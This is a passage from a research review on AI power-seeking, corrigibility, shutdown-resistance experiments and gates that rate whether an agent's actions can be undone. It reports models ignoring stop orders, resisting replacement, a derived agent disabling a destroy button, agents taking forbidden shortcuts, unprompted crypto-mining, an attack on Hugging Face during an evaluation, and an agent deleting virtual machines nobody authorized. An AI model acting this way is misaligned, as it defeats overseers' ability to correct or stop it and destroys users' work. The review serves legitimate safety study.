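Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld with one robot and one human. The human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know which square. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the human could pass. This shows that the objective can produce a sequence of helpful actions without any goal-specific reward. But the gridworld was built for this test, and it had only one human, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the proposal, which is how to add up the power of different people.

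For that, their 2025 paper gives each person a score of −1/X, where X = 2^W is the effective number of goals the person can achieve, and adds the scores. With two people, this protects anyone's last remaining choice:

| Effective number of options for each person | Total score |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −1 |
| 1 and 1,000,000 | −1.000001 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | −1.5 |
| 1, 1,000 and 1,000 | −1.002 |

Under this measure, taking away one person's last choice is never worthwhile if only one other person benefits, even if that person gains a million options, but it is worthwhile if two people each gain that many. According to a theorem in the 2026 paper, if we raise each 1/X to the power ξ, the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who each start with two options can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. Protecting that choice against the gains of a thousand others takes a ξ of about 10, and against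 those of everyone alive, about 33.

No fact about the world determines the right value of ξ. It sets how much of one person's freedom may be given up for other people's, and it is one of six such parameters in the theory. Others set how heavily the robot weights later power compared with present power, and how strongly it avoids uncertainty. So the measure can be computed without knowing what people want, but somebody has to decide how to weigh people against one another. The designer also has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that a training process might produce convenient but inaccurate ones.

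They derive some attractive behaviour from the theory. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the robot starts again whenever the answers disagree. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot would tend to ask once. It would also avoid offering people more options than they can handle.

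Other predictions are less welcome. The robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It would usually leave its pause button working, but Heitzig and Potham calculate that, for most values of the model's parameters, it would disable a button that destroys it, because its owner would permanently lose its help if the button were pressed.

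This last prediction is the most troubling. An agent that maximizes human power protects itself whenever it believes it is helpful, and if that belief is wrong, people may need to destroy it to correct the mistake. AUP discourages this kind of self-protection by penalizing gains in ability.

### Helping one person and hindering another

An agent that serves one person may take power from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using three figures on a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with their own goals. Boxes and walls blocked the way, and whenever the user or bystander reached a goal, a new one appeared elsewhere.

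They measured the bystander's empowerment by how much information the bystander's actual moves carried about the state of the grid three steps later. This measure can detect a loss that reachability misses. For example, a person might use a thermostat's four settings equally often. If the temperature follows the dial, the person's choice carries 2 bits of information about the temperature. If an assistant sets the temperature regardless of the dial, the house may still go through all four temperatures, so every state remains reachable, but the person's choice carries 0 bits.

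The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives. One was to maximize the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's current goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
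|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice between the two objectives made no clear difference for the weaker assistants but a large one for the stronger ones. An assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximized empowerment already modeled those movements as random, so it had less to gain by freezing the bystander.

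The assistant sometimes harmed the bystander without an obvious attack. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so one that leaves it alone looks harmful in comparison. The same behaviour would be neutral if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The random baseline also makes the middling percentages hard to interpret. In four of the eight combinations, the bystander was at least as well off as with the random assistant in most layouts. The 96% figure is much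 stronger evidence that a capable assistant with a narrow objective can harm a bystander.

In a separate set of 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

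### Putting deference first

Nayebi keeps a version of AUP but no longer relies on it to protect human control. His agent has five separate objectives, which in order of weight are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low by a measure based on AUP, and doing its task. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning the agent stays open to correction and shutdown.

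The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a higher-priority objective. If task utility runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all of Nayebi's conditions. If the smallest penalty is 0.01, the impact objective must weigh more than 200 times as much as the task. Even a tiny avoidable impact then outweighs any gain the agent could make on the task. With an ordinary AUP penalty, by contrast, the designer chooses how much impact to accept for the sake of the task.

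Nayebi first proves that the agent is corrigible in a game with a single round. The agent can act at once and disable its switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or shut the agent down. The proof shows that it always waits, which is unsurprising because the objective with the most weight gives 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else. The impact objective then only affects which truthful message the agent sends with its proposal. The proof also assumes that some truthful message has no impact, which may be false if the action the person approves changes an auxiliary score.

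The impact term differs from AUP in two ways. First, it compares the world's scores on the auxiliary functions before and after an action, while AUP compares the most the agent could achieve on them. The term measures ability only if the designer picks functions that describe one, such as whether the off-switch works. Second, its null action leaves the world exactly as it is, but in most environments the world changes even when the agent does nothing. If a person eats the sushi on a conveyor belt, the term could count the missing sushi as the agent's impact.

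Deference doesn't guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, a proposed action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the person always approves the action. The agent defers perfectly, and the person ends up with −2. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who shuts the agent down whenever its proposal looks worse than shutting down.

The guarantees weaken over many rounds. Even at best, the proof holds only for discount factors below 1/3, so a reward two rounds away counts for less than a ninth of a present one. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of rewards. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.3, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error in the agent's learning or planning by about 73,000, so the bound is informative only if those errors are tiny.

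The condition for a net benefit to people is even stricter. The worst expected task utility in any safe round must be at least as high as the most a single round can yield, so every safe round would have to reach the maximum. Even then, the published formula allows no error. Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests how to estimate each objective in a language model, but the long-run guarantees don't yet cover a system that learns imperfectly and plans far ahead.

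## What trained AI systems show about seeking power

The convergence theorems concern agents that maximize a reward or utility function, and nobody knows whether trained language models do this. Researchers have instead tested how these models behave when staying switched on or breaking a rule would help them finish a task.

### A test for convergent behaviour

If an AI agent ignores an order to stop while it is fixing a bug, it may be protecting its ability to finish, but it may also have misread the order. The behaviour would be good evidence of instrumental convergence if it met three conditions:

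1. The agent pursues the same means, such as staying on or gathering resources, under many different goals.
2. Nobody has told it to pursue that means.
3. It gives up the means when the means no longer helps.

If an agent resists shutdown while pursuing one goal, that shows only that staying on was useful for that goal. An agent that gathers money it can never spend must have a reason other than usefulness to its goal, such as habit. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem predicts that most goals compatible with an agent's training will favour avoiding shutdown, but only an experiment can show whether a real system behaves as if it had such a goal.

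### Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each one off at a random point and inserted an order to stop. They then gave the edited recording to a model and noted whether it stopped, asked for a delay, refused or carried on. The model could also check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator.

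The researchers tested seven recent models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the order and ten positions per task, for 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, both standard benchmarks, and in 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature check and no longer told the models who their operator was. The table gives the share of Terminal-Bench tests in which each model didn't comply.

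| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

A model that ignores an unsigned stop order may be doing what its owner would want. When the researchers planted fake stop orders in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. But doubt about the sender can't explain every failure to comply. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the signature. In one test, Kimi confirmed the order and then asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

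One of the six messages told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. If agents carry on in order to finish something useful, this message should remove their reason to do so. It produced the lowest rate in all three collections, at 0.3% in the developers' sessions compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. However, a message that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt had a rate of 0.4% in those sessions, even though it left the task as valuable as before. The wording may therefore explain why the cancellation message produced a lower rate than the plain order.

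Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.948 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2. The average for the developers' sessions was 0.788, about the same as for transcripts of real use. Non-compliance was still low in these more realistic sessions, which is mildly reassuring.

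The agents had no instruction to resist, and the same behaviour appeared across many tasks, though all involved software. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method tests only whether an agent obeys an order it has received. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

### Forbidden shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to testing whether agents give up a means that doesn't help. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can ask for an extension or take another team's credits without the required approval. Other shortcuts keep a machine running past its scheduled shutdown or leave hidden notes for later sessions.

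Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total, or 210 per condition. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rates below are calculated from the published differences between conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
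|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Agents rarely used a permitted shortcut that didn't help, so they weren't moving credits or disabling controls for its own sake. Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect on their behavior, and raising the stakes had none. These comparisons are good evidence that usefulness influences what the agents do.

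These cases are weaker evidence of convergence, because each task had its own shortcut. An agent that takes another team's credits and an agent that overrides a maintenance pause have both put their task ahead of a rule, but they pursued different means. Three of the seven tasks also accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

From the records, the agents appear to have acted mostly to finish their tasks. The researchers found a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 cases. In 74 of these the agent tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that contained the relevant rules. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the highest rates, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding a reminder of the policy. Filing a report gains an agent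 no credits, so the effect of the reporting option suggests that the agents were not seeking credits for their own sake.

### The maths problems and the shutdown script

In an earlier experiment, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, had models work through simple maths problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), each model learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, often sabotaged the script. However, the 2026 paper argues that most of the results for twelve other models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

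Critics replied that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. A similar experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supports this reply. It tested each version of the instructions 1,000 times and counted a run as a failure unless the model let the shutdown happen immediately.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
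| It must allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in every run. Palisade tried clearer wording too but still saw some resistance, so the result depends on the exact wording and set-up. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the original behaviour.

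In the last row of the table, the model complied once it had nothing left to finish, which is some evidence that resistance ends when it stops being useful. A defender of the convergence argument can count this as a success, because the models resisted shutdown when staying on helped with the assigned task. Critics can accept that and still deny that the models have a general preference for survival. Palisade's researchers never claimed such a preference, and they also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task.

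The disagreement matters because a designer can override a goal given in a prompt by adding a sentence to the prompt, but this might not override a goal that a model had acquired in training.

### Playing the system that faces replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) removed the unfinished task and asked models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model defended keeping the old system when answering as that system but recommended the switch when answering as the new one.

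The study covered 23 models and 1,000 scenarios. Thirteen of the models reversed their advice in this way more than 40% of the time. The rate was 78% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When models answered as neutral outsiders, their verdicts tended to match those they gave as the replacement, so most of the bias came from answering as the system already in use.

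This is poor evidence for convergence, because the models had no further goal that keeping the old system would serve. A person asked to speak for each side in turn might also reverse their advice. Claude's low rate isn't clearly a sign of good judgement, because in a separate test with real benchmark scores it often agreed to be replaced by models with weaker results.

Other findings fit more than one explanation. Telling Qwen3-30B that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered its rate from 77% to 68%, and from 33% to 17% in the Qwen3-30B model trained to reason at length. Instrumental convergence could explain this, because a similar successor would probably pursue the same goals. Imitation of human writing could also explain it, because people in that writing often mind a successor less if it resembles them.

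More reasoning generally reduced the bias. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. If models were inferring that survival is useful, one might expect more reasoning to increase the bias. But reasoning may also help a model detect a test. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen that this was an evaluation, its rate fell to 20%.

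### Changes during training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 prompts about evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these prompts to 16 publicly released versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning.

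| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The peak at step 200 is uncertain because it is only six answers above the level before reinforcement learning began, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the answers at that step. The later fall is more reliable, since the two judges agreed on 88% of the final answers. Preliminary results for a larger version of the model also show a fall, from 36% after the first stage to 22% at the end.

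These results count against the idea that any training for success makes a model seek power. They don't contradict the convergence argument, because the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems, and staying switched on or gathering resources would do little to improve those answers. The benchmark also measures what a model writes rather than what it does, and the researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Some of the fall could be an artefact if later versions reasoned for longer and reached the limit before answering.

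*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a language model trained to carry out software tasks, diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. Security alerts showed traffic from the training servers that looked like mining, along with attempts to reach internal network resources. The developers matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code. No prompt had asked for the mining, and the tasks didn't require it.

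The mining clearly meets the condition that nobody asked for it. But the developers did not identify a goal that the mined currency would serve, or report how often the agent mined or whether it stopped when mining was useless. They called the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use, which could simply mean that the behaviour arose while the agent was using its tools. The agent might also have reproduced a pattern from its training data, since mining programs are common online.

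In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

### Telling the explanations apart

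Convergence explains resistance to shutdown by its usefulness for whatever goal the agent has. There are at least three rival explanations. A model may imitate human writing, in which threatened machines often fight back. It may be over-eager, because its training rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it carries on regardless. Or it may be trying to obey unclear instructions and guessing wrongly. The explanations predict different responses when researchers change the experiment:

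| Change | Convergence | Imitation | Over-eagerness | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent will finish the job equally well | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The prompt no longer resembles a story about a threatened machine | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change |
| The prompt ranks stopping above the task | Depends on the agent's goal | Depends on the role | Some resistance may remain | Resistance disappears |
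| The agent can take resources that would help with later goals but not this task | Takes them | Depends on the role | Leaves them | Leaves them if the rules are clear |

Unclear instructions explain much of what happened in the maths experiment, but they don't explain why agents confirmed an order and carried on, or read a rule and broke it. Over-eagerness fits those cases better. Imitation plausibly explains why some models changed their advice when their role changed, and perhaps why ROME mined.

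Convergence and over-eagerness are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that an agent will try to stay on until its task is done. Researchers could adapt the method of Biyani and colleagues by telling the agent in half of the tests that an identical agent will immediately take over and finish the task. An agent that cares about the result would then have little reason to resist shutdown, while one with a habit of finishing what it starts would probably keep working. The tests should include tasks that involve outside software and tasks that an agent can complete only by stopping.

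Such an experiment would still use goals from the prompt. Biyani and colleagues suggest also testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to be misaligned. Suppose such a model resisted a clear order to shut down, but stopped resisting when a copy could pursue the trained goal equally well. Neither unclear instructions nor a habit of finishing assigned tasks would explain that result. If it held for many different trained goals, it would be strong evidence of convergence.

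## Judging whether an AI agent's actions can be undone

A language model becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools, such as programs that edit files, query databases or send messages. The model runs a tool by writing a *tool call*, a short instruction with details such as a file name or an address. A separate program, here called a gate, can inspect each call before the tool runs. In several schemes from 2026, the gate rates how well someone could undo the action, then allows it, refers it to a person or blocks it.

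A penalty in training, by contrast, lowers the agent's reward, so the agent may still break the vase if the task's reward is high enough, and the caution it learned may fail in a new setting. A gate is applied to a finished model, and the actions it blocks stay blocked whatever their reward. But a gate usually checks one tool call at a time and requires information about what each tool does. Relative reachability requires a model of which states lead to which, and nobody has such a model of a company's database and everyone who reads it. People therefore write the ratings themselves, often with help from an AI.

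### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (April 2026) is about users who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose a user asks for an indoor dinner, the agent emails a proposal to the guests, and the user then decides on an outdoor barbecue. The paper sorts the agent's actions into four classes, which determine how hard the change will be to make.

| Class | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new request |
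|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of the reverse action, usually small |
| Compensable | Sending an email, which the agent can follow with a correction | The cost of the correction, always more than zero |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new request at any cost |

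("Idempotent" normally describes an action that has no further effect when repeated. Here it means one that changes nothing at all.)

The paper calls the last column the Irreversibility Cost Principle. Its proof takes the costs directly from the definitions, so the principle can't be used to decide which class a tool belongs to. It does show that a smarter model won't help once a payment has settled. A company can reduce the cost only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving the irreversible step until last.

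The paper also defines a task's *reversibility ratio* ρ as the share of its tools in the first two classes. It states that an agent taking n steps will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This is true only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. With three tools for reading and one for email, the ratio is 0.75, so the formula predicts an average of at least three emails in twelve steps, but an agent might read eleven files and send only one email.

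When the request changes, the paper's rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, reverse everything from there on, and make a new plan. The paper proves that this is the cheapest choice among plans that undo everything after some point, but it doesn't consider other plans. An agent that ordered the wrong cake and then hired the right band would therefore cancel both.

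In a test with simulated tools, the researchers ran each method 144 times using the language model DeepSeek-V3, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that followed the rule scored 3.07 on average and threw away 0.78 completed steps per run. Agents that started again from scratch scored 3.17 and threw away 11.41. Agents that kept all their work and added the new request to their instructions scored 2.78. The rule clearly saves work compared with starting again, but no real person had received the emails that the agents corrected.

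### A score for the way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 instead of a class. Before an agent changes anything, the program searches for a series of tool calls that would undo the change. It relies on rules about which tool reverses which, written by a person for each kind of business. Each rule has a weight w for how confident its writer is in it.

| What the rules say about the action | Score |
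|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up permanently | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A series of steps gets the score of its worst step, and the gate blocks anything that scores below 0.80. Suppose the agent wants to book a flight that can be canceled for a fee, and the rule has a weight of 0.9. If the writer set the loss at 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the booking goes ahead. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.72 and the gate blocks the booking. The program can also require the user's confirmation or only keep a log, but Kang and colleagues have reliable comparisons only for blocking actions outright.

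They tested the gate on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models and attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. With the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. With the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times. Customers are often entitled to return what they bought, so some of these refusals were probably mistakes, although nobody checked them individually.

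A further experiment makes it hard to attribute the airline result to the reversibility score. The researchers removed every rule except those for exact reversals. The airline had none, so the gate refused nearly every change. The model's task score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules, so refusing almost all changes did just as well as working out how to undo them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

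### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) is by two authors at Two Much Labs, a small Singapore company, who tested their own rating tool. They use five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
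| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A complete record of the previous state exists, and the agent can get at it.
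2. The agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of old passwords or permissions, for instance, may meet the first condition even though the agent lacks the authority to reinstate any of them. The third condition is also why the scheme puts a message to an outsider in R4, even if the agent can delete it afterwards. *Revisable by Design*, by contrast, calls a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Any statistic about irreversible actions depends on which of these views the person counting takes.

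The authors rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. One author then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the original list, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. An AI proposed most of the reviewer's ratings, and the reviewer approved them in batches, so even the matches don't independently confirm the original ratings.

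The disagreement is most worrying for R1, the only class in which the policy lets an agent change things without asking first. The reviewer checked all 31 tools that the original list had put in R1, left one there, and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change or who would repair it. But a company that adopted the original list would let agents act alone in cases where the tool's own makers couldn't agree that it was safe.

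The gate would also have requested approval 1,904 times across recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, compared with 1,895 times for a crude rule of requesting it before every change. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Using five classes therefore did not reduce interruptions in this test, and people who get requests in most tasks may stop reading them.

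### Erasing a colleague's work

The paper's most useful experiments test attempts to undo an action. In one set, an agent edits a text file after saving a copy, and in some trials a colleague then edits the same file. This set tests three ways to recover, each on four versions of the text.

| Way to recover | Nobody edited afterwards | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
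|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Works | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the saved copy gives exactly the file the agent started with, so a test that checks only for the old state would count all twelve trials in the first row as successes, even though the recovery destroyed someone else's work in eight of them.

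Recovery also went wrong with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, called commits. The usual command for stepping back one version cleanly undid an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had made a commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on the disk. In another trial, the agent committed partway through merging two lines of work, and the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

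In the database trials, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table put the database back exactly as it was before the agent acted, but also destroyed the colleague's row.

The Git command removed the wrong commit because it steps back from the newest one, whoever made it. The file and database recoveries destroyed the colleague's work because they used the starting state as the baseline. The owner of the text file wants the file as it would be now if the agent had done nothing, which is the inaction baseline. That version has the colleague's paragraph without the agent's, and merging produces it when the edits don't overlap. The database is harder because the colleague's row is in a table that wouldn't exist without the agent. No recovery can remove the table and keep the row in it, so someone has to choose. The more cautious procedures in these trials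 stopped there and changed nothing, which left the choice to a person.

A rating can therefore go out of date soon after the action. Creating a table is easy to undo in the first minute but may be hard to undo a week later, when twenty people have used it. The gate runs before any of this happens.

Even when no colleague is involved, a single rating may not be correct for every use of a tool. In one test, browser tabs containing unsaved writing were closed and then reopened. Text in a plain box came back in the Chromium and Firefox browsers tested but not in Safari, while text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. These were all small tests on made-up files, chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery works in practice. But they do show that having an undo command is a poor reason to let an agent act alone.

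### How often agents do something irreversible

The best-known figure for agents in real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build on its Claude models. Claude itself then classified about 8,000 of them (0.8%) as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

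This figure is a share of the calls agents make, so it is compatible with a list in which 21.5% of the available tools are irreversible. An agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit the same files repeatedly and each edit counts as a separate call.

Even when a low share of calls is irreversible, many tasks can include an irreversible step. If the 0.8% were spread at random, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't group calls by task, so the study doesn't show how many tasks include one.

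Other errors could make the figure too high or too low. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests in which nothing real happened. A single call often doesn't show whether a deleted file had a backup, or whether a colleague had already built on a change that the agent could otherwise reverse.

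Anthropic also found that people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are watching and stepping in when necessary. This is a sensible way to supervise file edits, but it doesn't work for emails, because the recipient already has the message by the time the user objects. A gate could suit these users well if it required approval only for the rare actions that can't be undone.

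Developers run their own tests for destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one in which an agent has to finish a difficult task without overwriting changes a user has made in the same files. The testers deliberately put those changes in the agent's way, so the scores don't reflect everyday use.

| Model | Left the user's changes alone | Also completed the task correctly |
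|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be careful in this test, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without them. The newer flagship, Sol, was slightly worse at leaving changes alone and no better overall.

OpenAI also monitored Sol while its own staff used it for programming. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take serious actions that users would have objected to, though OpenAI describes the rate as low. In one case, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. It later reported that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. A reversibility rating alone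 would not have prevented this, because the user had already approved an irreversible action. Approval has to cover the exact machines as well as the kind of action.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's next flagship model, Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that models can sometimes recognize an evaluation, which limits how well such results predict behaviour in real use.

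People outside the company have lost data too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that two developers had complained publicly about files they couldn't recover, and that OpenAI then confirmed that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. In these cases, users had switched on full access and the model was running outside a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. The model tried to overwrite $HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and accidentally deleted the whole folder. OpenAI called it an honest mistake and said it would add safeguards.

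The scheme in *Can You Undo It?* rates what a call does when it works as requested. Here the model was trying to do something trivial but wrote a dangerous command. To catch the error, a gate would have to determine what the command would delete, or treat any command it couldn't interpret as irreversible. The second option is safer, but an agent that writes its own commands all day would trigger many questions.

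### What a reversibility rating leaves out

Ratings work well for disclosure when a tool's purpose is to send something, but poorly when information leaves through a tool meant for something else. Reading a private file and fetching a web page are both rated R0 because neither changes anything. But an agent can put the file's contents into the web address it fetches, which reveals them to whoever runs that website.

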